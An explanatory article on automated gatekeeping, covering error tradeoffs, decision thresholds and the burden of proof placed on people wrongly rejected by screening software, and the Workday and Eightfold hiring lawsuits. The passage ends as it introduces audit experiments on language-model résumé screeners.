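# Automated gatekeeping: how AI systems screen job applicants, online accounts and insurance claims, and how people prove themselves to them

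## How automated screening works and who carries the burden of proof

Automated screening is the use of software to score people or their requests and to pass, delay or reject them based on that score. Employers use it to screen job applications, websites to screen accounts, and insurers to screen claims. The gatekeeper is the organisation that runs the screening and decides how to act on the scores, whether it wrote the software or bought it. Screening wrongly accepts some people and wrongly turns others away. Those wrongly turned away often have to show that the software erred without having seen their score or spoken to anyone.

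### From data to decision

Most systems follow the same sequence. The gatekeeper gathers data about a person, such as a résumé, a pattern of clicks or a hospital record, and software turns the data into a score. Comparing the score with a threshold set by the gatekeeper determines the outcome, such as whether an applicant gets an interview or an account is locked. The person may then be able to object.

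Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, formalize the sequence. A gatekeeper usually wants to know something it cannot observe, such as whether a borrower will repay. So it measures features that tend to go with repayment, estimates a probability from them, and compares it with the threshold. A refusal can then be wrong in several ways. The borrower's file may be accurate and the estimate sound, but she would have repaid anyway. The model may misjudge files like hers. Or the file may contain somebody else's debts. If she objects, she needs different evidence for each kind of mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues also treat the choice of threshold as an ethical one, because it sets how much risk of a wrong decision the gatekeeper will accept.

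A false positive is a legitimate person or claim that the system wrongly flags or rejects. A false negative is a bot, a fraudster or an unsuitable case that it wrongly lets through. Research on hiring often reverses these labels, since a "positive" there is a suitable candidate. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), for example, a good applicant the employer rejects is a false negative. The fraud-detection convention, in which a positive is a flag, works for every kind of screening, including hiring.

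Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, and rival systems show a similar tradeoff. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, tested how well systems pick out related profiles. The systems found between 17% and 79% of the true matches and rejected between 71% and 97% of the false ones. Those that found more true matches also tended to accept more false ones.

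### Why a good detector can flag mostly people

Suppose a website has 1,000,000 accounts and 1% of them are bots. Its detector catches 95% of the bots and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It therefore flags 9,500 of the 10,000 bots and 9,900 of the 990,000 people. About 51% of the 19,400 flagged accounts belong to people, even though the detector has classified almost 99% of all accounts correctly.

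The cause is the base rate, the share of bots among all accounts. People outnumber bots 99 to one, so a small error rate among people produces as many flags as a high success rate among bots. If only 0.1% of accounts were bots, 91% of the same detector's flags would fall on people. At 10% bots, fewer than 9% would. If the vendor had tested the detector on a sample that was half bots and half people, about 99% of its flags would have been right, but that figure would be a poor estimate of its accuracy on the website. Elkan (2001) proved the general rule for converting a probability from one base rate to another in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The rule assumes that only the proportions of bots and people change, and that each group looks the same to the detector as before.

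An average error rate also doesn't show who is most affected by the errors. In another *EHR-Bench* task, systems rejected at least 99.5% of non-matching pairs from different categories but only 5% to 23% of those from the same category, so the easier cross-category pairs raised the average. A bot detector that is wrong about 1% of people overall may be wrong far more often about the few whose behaviour resembles a bot's.

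### Where a gatekeeper sets the threshold

Let p be the probability that an account is abusive. Flagging the account does harm only if its owner is legitimate, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_wrong, where C_wrong is the cost of a wrongful flag. Letting it through does harm only if it is abusive, at an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper course when p × C_miss exceeds (1 − p) × C_wrong, which rearranges to:

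p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states the rule in this form and credits it to Elkan. The legal scholar John Kaplan had proposed an equivalent formula for juries earlier, in 1968. Under his formula, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds a threshold set by the relative harm of convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*).

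If a missed bot costs the website 95 and a wrongful flag costs it 5, perhaps in a support agent's time, the website should flag every account with more than a 5% probability of abuse. It will then lock accounts that are, by its own estimate, 90% likely to belong to people. This is rational. Elkan points out that a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's illustrative figures, annoying a wrongly refused customer costs the bank $20, stopping a fraud gains it $20, a good payment earns it 2%, and a fraudulent one loses it the whole sum. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, and a $100 payment only above about 15%. The calculation includes the customer's trouble only to the extent that it costs the bank money.

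If the person behind a wrongly locked account loses 300 in missed work or lost contacts, counting that loss raises the cost of a wrongful flag from 5 to 305, and the threshold for locking an account rises to about 76%. The flagged accounts in the example above were on average 49% likely to be bots. Locking all of them saves the website 902,500 and costs it 49,500, while the people among them lose 2,970,000.

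The formula is reliable only if it counts all the relevant losses from both wrongful flags and undetected abuse. Wrongful flags can lose the gatekeeper customers and lead to lawsuits, so a firm with strong competitors or a watchful regulator may choose a higher threshold without being told to. Undetected abuse also hurts other users, who receive the spam or pay for the fraud through higher prices. A quick and reliable appeal reduces the loss to the person wrongly flagged. The following figures are all invented, but the direction of each change is general.

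| Costs counted | Wrongful flag | Miss | Flag above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper's costs only | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Plus the person's loss of 300 | 305 | 95 | 76% |
| Plus harm of 600 to other users from each miss | 305 | 695 | 31% |
| Same, but a fast appeal cuts the person's loss to 20 | 25 | 695 | 3% |

The last row is the most favourable to gatekeepers. If mistakes are easy to undo, flagging on slight suspicion can be right even after counting everyone's losses, so much depends on whether the appeal process works.

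*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) applied the same formula to a detector of malicious edits, but with the opposite priority, treating a wrongly flagged good edit as worse than a missed bad one. Once a wrongful flag was weighted more than 30 times as heavily as a miss, the best threshold in the tests reached 1, and the detector could not usefully tell good edits from bad ones.

*To do or not to do* (2021) notes that the rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the accounts given an estimate of 5% really are abusive. Many models produce scores that only rank cases, so a fraud score of 80 out of 100 need not mean an 80% chance of fraud. A gatekeeper that reads the score that way may set its threshold far from where it intended. The usual remedy is to test thresholds on past cases, which works only if someone recorded their outcomes.

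### The case for screening

Gatekeepers have good reasons to screen by machine, the most obvious being the volume of cases. An employer with far more able applicants than openings loses little by overlooking some of them, while every unsuitable person who passes the first stage takes up further interviews. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* accepts that some preference for rejecting suitable people over passing unsuitable ones is socially reasonable. That preference is harder to defend when the errors fall mostly on one group. If an employer's data help it judge men more accurately than women, it can keep unsuitable people off its shortlist by rejecting more of the women, including many who would have done well, and it loses nothing by this if there are plenty of men to choose from. Lawyers call the result disparate impact, which means a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages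 a protected group more than others, whatever the intent.

Fraud gives gatekeepers a second argument for their thresholds, and also a reason to keep their rules secret, because people can use a published rule for catching fake accounts to make fakes that are harder to catch. Gatekeepers can also point out that human screeners tire, disagree with each other and have prejudices of their own, whereas software applies the same rule in every case.

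*On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 1996) makes the principled case for acting on weak evidence. Schauer and Zeckhauser put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at roughly 95% certainty and argue that people wrongly apply this criminal-trial standard to other decisions. In their view, a school with several applicants for a teaching post may pass over one of them if there is a 6% chance that the applicant harasses students, provided it does so privately and gives no reasons. They argue that hiring a harasser does much more harm than disappointing an innocent teacher.

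Schauer and Zeckhauser attach conditions, though, that much automated screening does not easily meet. A public finding of wrongdoing needs stronger evidence because its stigma harms a person's later chances. Dismissal needs stronger evidence than a refusal to hire because people build their lives around what they already have. By that reasoning, closing a ten-year-old account calls for more proof than declining to open one. Schauer and Zeckhauser also hesitate when the person may have been misidentified. If a teacher called Ralph Bizzle has a conviction and 17 teachers share the name, the chance that a given Bizzle is the offender is again 6%, but in the other 94% of cases there is nothing suspicious about the teacher at all.

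Their argument also relies on the idea that a rejected teacher may find work at another school. That assumption is less safe when many employers buy the same software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined data from one vendor and found that the rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere they applied was significantly higher than the paper's statistical baseline predicted. In data from an experiment with U.S. employers that did not share a screening procedure, the rate stayed close to the baseline.

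### How the burden moves to the person

The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence, and it falls on whoever loses if no more is produced. In court, it usually rests on the side that brings the claim, so a defendant can say nothing and still win. Automated screening often reverses this by making rejection the default, so an account stays locked or an insurance claim stays unpaid until the person acts.

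How much evidence the person must then provide depends on the threshold. A website that flags accounts with at least a 5% chance of being bots will restore one only when the probability that a human owns it is at least 95%. For a typical flagged account in the example, that takes evidence about 18 times as likely to come from a person as from a bot. At a threshold of 76%, the website would never have locked the same account, so its owner would need no evidence. Some things are nearly impossible to prove, such as never having used a bot. Lawyers call this *probatio diabolica*, the devil's proof, and one traditional remedy is to shift the burden to the other side.

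In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what standard of proof a state must meet to commit a man indefinitely to a mental hospital. The Court reasoned that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the parties, and that an individual should not bear an equal share when the possible injury to him is significantly greater than the harm to the state. It required "clear and convincing" evidence, a level between the ordinary civil standard and the criminal one. The Court also observed that some jurisdictions raise the standard in civil fraud cases to protect the defendant's reputation. This reasoning, which weighs the person's loss, resembles the second row of the table. But the ruling binds governments, and a private company that filters résumés has no such constitutional duty to applicants.

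The burden of proof is heavier when the reason for a rejection is hidden. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues that a candidate who knows only that an opaque system rejected her has nothing to challenge. It proposes an audit that would tell her, for instance, that she would have advanced if proxies for a protected trait had not lowered her score by a stated number of points. Even a stated reason may not help much. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a loan applicant who is told that her credit history is insufficient. She understands the decision but cannot check the data, test whether a correction would change the result, or compare herself with similar applicants.

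Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that ought to overturn a decision by the gatekeeper's own standards: a wrong entry in the data, a fact the system never considered, and disagreement among models. If several equally well-supported models give conflicting results for the same person, the gatekeeper has little ground for insisting on the one it happened to pick. The person is likely to have only the neglected fact, because the gatekeeper holds the recorded data and the rival models and has little incentive to share evidence that could be used to challenge its decisions.

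Appeals take time and sometimes money. If someone has 300 at stake and a one-in-ten chance of success, an appeal that costs her more than 30 isn't worth making, even if she is certain that she is human. She gives up, and a gatekeeper that uses appeals to count errors may record the flag as correct.

Evidence of false positives is also easily lost because a gatekeeper sees outcomes only for the people it accepts, a problem called selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how this makes fairness hard to measure, since the comparison needs outcomes for people the gatekeeper turned away. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) had the same problem with a firm's records, which held hiring and offer outcomes only for applicants who got an interview. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns developers against coding such gaps as failures. If no recruiter looked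 at an applicant, her outcome is missing, and a model that learns to treat her as unsuitable uses an old rejection as a reason for a new one.

Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least partial access to evidence, but in only one of the 11 where they had none. In one of the successes, the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained a $365,000 settlement from a tutoring company. It won the settlement because it could compare results across applicants and show that the software filtered out older ones, a pattern no single applicant could have seen.

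The gap is striking, but it does not measure how much access would help a future challenger. Stewart says selection almost certainly explains part of it, since strong cases attract lawyers and lawyers obtain documents. The coding may also widen the gap. A single researcher coded every case and, in borderline ones, counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is also a sign of a strong case. Even with full scrutiny of the algorithm, all six cases against online platforms failed because U.S. law shields platforms from that kind of liability.

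### Technological due process

The legal idea behind most of these complaints goes back to *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron. Due process is the constitutional rule that a government must give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away their liberty or property. Citron argued that software was undermining both protections, using evidence from American public agencies. Colorado's benefits system had issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions since its launch in September 2004, many of them because programmers had mistranslated the rules into code. Because such software treats every case alike, it can repeat one mistake in every case. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, against a national rate of 5.5%, though a before-and-after comparison in one state cannot prove that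 the software caused the whole rise.

Notice failed because several systems kept no audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so the agency itself could not explain why it had cut someone's benefits. Hearings failed because officers who were impartial between human witnesses tended to presume that the computer was right, a habit known as automation bias. A claimant would need an expert to overcome that presumption, and courts were unlikely to provide one. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the 1976 case that governs such questions, courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefit, and an expert costs more than one person's food stamps are worth. Citron replied that this comparison suits human decisions, where a better hearing costs the same each time, but that a software error has to be found only once, and fixing it protects every later claimant at almost no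 further cost.

The article also described uneven testing. Officials will probably study and fix the algorithm if a terrorist slips past an airport watch list, but probably not if the list stops a four-year-old. Citron argued that correcting only one type of error tends to build bias into the system.

Citron wanted agencies to keep using automation, and considered software preferable where consistency matters more than discretion or where human prejudice is the greater danger. Citron proposed compulsory audit trails, training for hearing officers about automation bias, written reasons whenever an officer relies on a computer's finding, public source code, and tests on difficult hypothetical cases before a system goes live.

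Six years later, *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) extended the argument to scoring more widely, including the private scores that rate people as borrowers, employees and tenants. It argued that regulators should be able to test scoring systems, and that individuals should have a meaningful opportunity to challenge decisions based on scores that put them in the wrong category. The Constitution rarely helps against a private gatekeeper, so that opportunity has to come from a statute, a contract or the company's own policy.

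## Lawsuits over applicant scores: Workday and Eightfold

Job applicants in two American lawsuits are seeking that opportunity under statutes much older than the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in February 2023, applicants argue under civil rights laws that Workday's screening tools turn away too many people who are Black, female, disabled or over 40. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which began on 20 January 2026, applicants argue under a 1970 law on consumer reports that Eightfold scored them in secret. Neither court has decided whether the company broke the law. The rulings so far, all in the Workday case, concern which claims may go ahead, and at that stage a judge generally takes plausible allegations as true.

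### Between the applicant and the employer

Workday sells software that employers use to run hiring, from the job advert to the new employee's first day. Someone who clicks "apply" on an employer's website may be filling in a form on Workday's platform. The employer decides what the form asks and can switch on features that use AI to sort the answers. One of these, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills in the job posting and in the application and compares them. The employer sees a rating of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or a note that the rating is pending or that the software could not produce one. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case, quoted this description from Workday's answers to the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs also challenge Spotlight, which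 measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to look at again.

The effect of a "low" rating depends on the employer. In a March 2025 brief, Workday told the court that some customers read every application, some sort applicants into groups and reject a whole group with one email, and some look only at people a contact has recommended. Customers can also set fixed rules, such as rejecting anyone who won't relocate, and the software then sends the rejections automatically. Workday says that these rules involve no AI and that its AI never rejects anyone by itself. The plaintiffs point to Workday's website, which advertised faster hiring "by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Recruiters use "disposition" to mean recording an outcome for a candidate, usually a rejection.

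The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a recruiter who gets 500 applications and reads only the "strong" ones has set a threshold, even though the software rejected nobody. The number of applications makes this tempting. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about 13 applications for each offer.

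### The vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that screen applicants with Workday's tools, and that all of them rejected him. He sued Workday but none of the employers. This raised a legal problem, because federal discrimination law mainly applies to employers and Workday was not the one hiring.

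Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him rewrite it. On 12 July 2024, she ruled on the second version, rejecting the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose. She kept the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The statutes count an employer's agent as an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers let its software reject applicants, a traditional part of hiring. Karasik, Maatman and Schaller told employers in *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* that the ruling opened vendors of AI screening software to possible liability.

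Lin used a spreadsheet example to explain the ruling's limit. If an employer sorts applicants by age in Excel and refuses to interview the older ones, the maker of Excel is not the employer's agent. Workday would not be an agent either if its software only applied criteria that the employer had chosen. A rule against people who won't relocate seems to fit that description. Candidate Skills Match seems to fit it less well, because the employer supplies the posting but Workday's model determines what counts as a match.

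The agent theory lets an applicant with 100 rejections sue the vendor instead of 100 employers, few of which could explain how the score works. Under this theory, the vendor, which knows the most about the model, must also hand over evidence.

Lin's reasons for letting the claim proceed show how little evidence a plaintiff needs at the start. Mobley had been rejected every time, across many industries, including for work he was already doing as a contractor. Some rejections arrived early in the morning, before business hours, which suggested no person had read the application. But a fixed rule or a scheduled mass email could also send a rejection at that hour, and Workday says its customers use both.

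### What one rejection can prove

Mobley's surviving federal claims are for disparate impact, so he doesn't have to show that anyone meant to exclude him. He has to identify a specific hiring practice and show that it caused a significant disadvantage for a protected group. That requires evidence about the group, and a rejected applicant usually knows only their own result.

A common first test is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that U.S. federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group that gets through. A rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to an employer and its software passes 176 of them:

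| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| Women | 400 | 56 | 14% |

The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the software fails the test. It would have just met the 80% threshold if it had passed 64 women. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap of at least six percentage points would appear by chance in only about 1.5% of such samples.

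A rejected woman can see almost none of this. The software rejected 86% of the women but also 80% of the men, so her rejection is barely more likely in a biased system than in a fair one. If women had passed at the men's rate, 80 would have passed instead of 56. The gap therefore accounts for 24 of the 344 rejections, and the other 320 women would have been rejected anyway. Each rejected woman has about a 7% chance of being among the 24, and she can't find out whether she is. Experimenters can send matched résumés through a model and measure the gap directly, but a litigant has to work from the records of real applicants, which the employer or the vendor holds.

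A hundred rejections, unlike one, suggest that Mobley's chances were well below average, but they can't show whether the reason was his race, his age, his disability or the jobs he picked. Based on the 2024 totals, an average application had about a 7.6% chance of leading to an offer. If every application had that chance and the outcomes were independent, only about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. If the chance were 2% each time, because of a thin résumé or a habit of applying for very competitive jobs, about 13% of people would be.

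Combining results from different jobs can show a disparity even when the screening for each job is unbiased. For example, software might pass 10% of all applicants for one job and 40% for another, with no bias in either. If 900 of 1,000 older applicants choose the harder job and 900 of 1,000 younger ones choose the easier job, the software passes 13% of the older group and 37% of the younger. The combined figures fail the four-fifths rule badly. A plaintiff who pools data from hundreds of employers has to rule this out, and Workday has good reason to insist on a comparison job by job. Small samples can also mislead. If two of ten men and one of ten women pass, the women's rate is half the men's, but a single different decision would close the gap.

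The 1978 guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age, so the 80% line is at most a rough guide in an age case. Even if the plaintiff shows a statistical gap, the defendant can win by proving that the practice rested on a reasonable factor other than age.

### The age claim grows to 15,000 people

The obvious remedy for an applicant who can see only her own result is to sue with others. On 16 May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective for the age claim. It was open to people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom Workday had "denied employment recommendations". Lin defined that phrase to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that either the employer received the result or the software automatically rejected the applicant. She left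 open whether a "good" rating counts as a recommendation.

People must sign up to be part of a collective, unlike most class actions, and preliminary certification mainly means that potential members get a notice inviting them to join. Lin applied a low standard, asking only whether the plaintiffs had made substantial allegations of a single policy affecting them all. She identified that policy as Workday's use of AI to score and rank applicants. KEYT, a California television station, reported that Workday called the order a preliminary, procedural ruling based on allegations rather than evidence, which is a fair description.

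The order still matters for how it defines the injury. Workday wanted to limit the group to people who had met the minimum qualifications for every job and had never succeeded. Lin replied that when applicants seek an injunction against the practice, the harm is having to compete on unequal terms, so an applicant need not show that she would have got the job. This avoids the problem of the 24 women, since all 400 faced the same lower rate. It helps less with individual claims for damages, where Lin accepted that qualifications could matter.

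Workday also argued that the group was impossibly large, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin answered that an accusation of widespread discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

Their claim depends on a disputed reading of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967. Two federal appeals courts, for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that the Act lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Workday asked Lin to follow them, pointing out that Congress had tried and failed to add applicants and that the Supreme Court had recently told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws. Lin ruled for the applicants on 6 March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). She wrote that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments based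 on failed amendments, that an earlier decision in her district had not deferred to an agency, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's longstanding view was persuasive on its merits.

Workday then asked to take the question straight to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin, but was refused in early July 2026, according to Law360's running case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2023). The company can raise the question again after a final judgment. If the Ninth Circuit then sides with the other two appeals courts, all 15,000 people will lose the claim they joined, even if their statistics are strong.

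The applicants may also have less help from the federal government. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case, but *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination by race and sex. Private applicants can still sue despite the memo.

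### California law and guesses about health

In 2026, new plaintiffs joined Mobley and added claims of sex discrimination and of violations of California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday objected that many of the applicants neither lived in California nor had applied for jobs there. On 22 June, Lin let the California claims proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin also refused to make Workday's liability depend on whether its customers were liable. Under a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. If the plaintiffs prove their case, a vendor based in California could therefore owe duties under the state's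 law to applicants across the country, even where the employer has done nothing wrong.

The same order let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, pursue a disability claim. Lin had dismissed the claim in March because the complaint didn't explain how the software could disadvantage people with physical disabilities. The new version alleged that hiring tools can infer poor health from proxies, ordinary information that tends to go with a protected trait. Examples include employment gaps, medical leave, and a work history that fits a period of treatment and recovery.

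The mechanism is plausible because a model that has learned to favor unbroken careers will mark down many people who have been seriously ill, even without information about their illness. It will also mark down people who were raising children or had lost their jobs. But the order is no evidence that Workday's tools do this. As the law firm Duane Morris notes on its podcast, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Workday never argued that the proxy allegations were too weak. It argued only that Hughes had no permission to add them, and Lin disagreed. Workday describes Candidate Skills Match as a comparison of skills, but that description doesn't establish whether a career gap affects the rating.

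Workday won two smaller points when Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants and struck out a theory that Workday was liable for how it hires its own staff. In both cases the plaintiffs had gone beyond the changes she had allowed.

### Workday's defence

Workday denies that its tools discriminate and argues first that it makes none of the decisions. It says customers buy a standard product, much as they buy Microsoft Word, and choose which features to use and whom to hire. It also says that a person can read every application and that employers can ignore anything the AI reports. In the 2025 brief Workday went further and said that it doesn't recommend or screen candidates at all. Lin found this hard to reconcile with Workday's own description of Candidate Skills Match and with its website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations".

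Workday also says that it doesn't train its recruiting tools to use or even identify protected characteristics like race, age or disability. This is a good defense against the charge of deliberate discrimination, which Lin has already dismissed, but a weaker one against the claim that the tools produce discriminatory results, because a résumé can reveal a trait without stating it. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and a graduation year suggests someone's age. The plaintiffs also say that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so it learns to prefer similar people. Workday disputes this.

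Workday gave the most detailed version of its defence on 10 November 2026, when it opposed the plaintiffs' September request that Lin certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. It also asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that there is no single practice to put on trial, because two different companies built the three challenged features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to configure them. It also argues that recruiters and managers at hundreds of employers made the rejections, so a court would have to examine the agent question one job at a time.

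Workday also argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI ever scored the great majority of the 15,000 people, and that none has shown an injury traceable to the company. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is right, it is a serious weakness in an age case that is almost four years old. In 2025 Lin had suggested using graduation years as a substitute for age, at least to find people to notify. But applicants can't be expected to produce scores they never see, and Workday has told the court that it can look up a Candidate Skills Match score if the customer consents.

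Workday's last argument is that the plaintiffs fared the same whether or not an employer used the challenged features. Their declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not, and all ended in rejection or silence. This suggests that the plaintiffs were struggling for reasons unrelated to the AI, but it is weak evidence on whether the AI made things worse. In the example above, a woman faced an 86% chance of rejection from the biased software and would have faced 80% from a fair version, so a list of her rejections would look much the same either way. Only comparing rejection rates across many applicants could reveal the difference.

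Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she denies class status and breaks up the collective, the named plaintiffs can continue with their own claims and others can file separate cases, but few individuals could afford the experts needed to prove a disparity.

### Eightfold's score

Eightfold AI sells a competing applicant ranking to employers including Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer. Erin Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal in December 2025. Both application forms had "eightfold.ai/careers" in their web addresses. She got no interview, and she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California state court. The case now has a federal docket number.

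Their lawyers rely heavily on Eightfold's own publications to explain the score. According to Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, an Eightfold engineer described the process in three steps. First, a language model compares the meaning of the job description with that of the applicant's profile, so a machine learning engineer at a fintech company and a data scientist at an insurer can be rated as similar despite their different titles. Next, the software calculates more specific features, including the overlap in skills, whether the new job fits the applicant's seniority, and how closely the applicant resembles the hiring manager and successful employees in the same role. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes combines the features into a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point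 steps.

Eightfold stresses that the score rates how well a person fits one job, so the same person may get a 4 for one opening and a 2 for another. The outcomes in its training data include who got interviews, offers and jobs. A model trained on these partly learns what earlier employers liked. It also has the problem of selective labels, because nobody knows how the people those employers rejected would have performed.

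The plaintiffs mainly object to the file of personal data behind the score. They cite Eightfold's privacy policy as confirmation that the company takes professional data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow, and that it draws inferences about people's "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". They also allege "upon information and belief", meaning they suspect it but can't yet prove it, that Eightfold collected Kistler's social media profiles, location data and records of her internet activity. Kistler has never seen her score, and the plaintiffs haven't shown that a low score kept either of them from getting an interview.

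### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act would require

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, when private agencies were selling files on people's debts, drinking and marriages. The Act defines a consumer report as a communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, and that serves as a factor in decisions about credit, insurance or employment. If a Match Score is a consumer report, several steps in the hiring process have to change.

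Before getting the report, the employer must tell the applicant about it in a separate document, get her permission, and certify to the agency that it has done both. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must send her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can then dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete, and the agency must investigate and correct its errors. The agency must also follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. Kistler and Bhaumik say that Eightfold and its customers met none of these requirements. Damages for wilful violations run from $100 to $1,000, plus punitive damages, and a similar California law sets a minimum of $10,000.

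The copy from the employer would probably be the most valuable part. An applicant can also ask an agency for her file, but the Act allows the agency to leave out risk scores and other predictors.

In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it is not a consumer reporting agency, and that the Act does not cover software that analyses information people have given to employers for the employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). On this view Eightfold supplies a tool that employers use to evaluate their own applicants, which is close to what Workday says about itself.

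The strength of the argument depends on facts the court has yet to establish. If Eightfold adds material from LinkedIn or GitHub to an applicant's profile and sells the result, it resembles an ordinary background-check company, and the claim that it only handles what applicants supply is wrong. If it scores only the application, using a model it trained on other people's careers, the case is harder. In 2024 guidance that the plaintiffs cite, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that collecting consumer data to train such an algorithm could be enough to make a company a reporting agency. The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, so it now carries little weight. The plaintiffs' position is weakest if the software only compares an employer's own records with that employer's job description.

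National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) mentions another possible defence. The Act exempts information that comes solely from dealings between the consumer and whoever makes the report. That might protect an employer describing its own former employee, but it is a poor fit for a vendor that uses outside sources. As of 1 October 2026, Mills still described the case as testing whether the Act covers AI scoring tools.

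### Unequal results and secrecy

The two theories require very different proof. Mobley needs data on thousands of applicants, and his age claim could fail if, as Workday argues, the data exchanged in the case contain no ages. Workday could win even if no applicant ever saw a rating. Kistler needs no comparison group, and Eightfold could lose even if its scores were fair. If the Act applies, the main questions in her case are whether she got the disclosure, the copy and the chance to object, which one applicant can answer from her own inbox.

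The remedies differ as well. A victory for Kistler would let applicants correct a wrong job title or somebody else's employment history. It would do little for a person whose file is accurate but whose score is low because the model lowers scores for career gaps, since she would have no way to dispute how the model weighs the facts. A victory for Mobley could force a vendor to change the model, though an individual applicant might never learn what her old score was.

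Disclosure would also make cases like Mobley's easier to bring. Because no one had to send applicants their scores, Workday can say that most of the 15,000 have no evidence of being scored. A ruling against Eightfold might not change that. Workday says Candidate Skills Match uses only the job posting and the application, so a decision based on Eightfold's use of outside sources would not require Workday to disclose its ratings. Any duty to disclose them would then have to come from the newer state and European rules on automated hiring.

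## Experiments with AI résumé screeners and interviewers

Researchers can study AI screening without waiting for a court to release anyone's scores, because they can write the applications themselves. In most of their experiments, they send invented or anonymized résumés to general-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and tell the model to act as a recruiter. These experiments show how a model responds when one detail about an applicant changes, which nobody can learn from a single rejection, but they don't show what Workday's or Eightfold's products do. In one much larger experiment, with real applicants and jobs, an AI interviewer helped people get hired.

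### How an audit isolates the effect of a name

In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with language models in place of employers.

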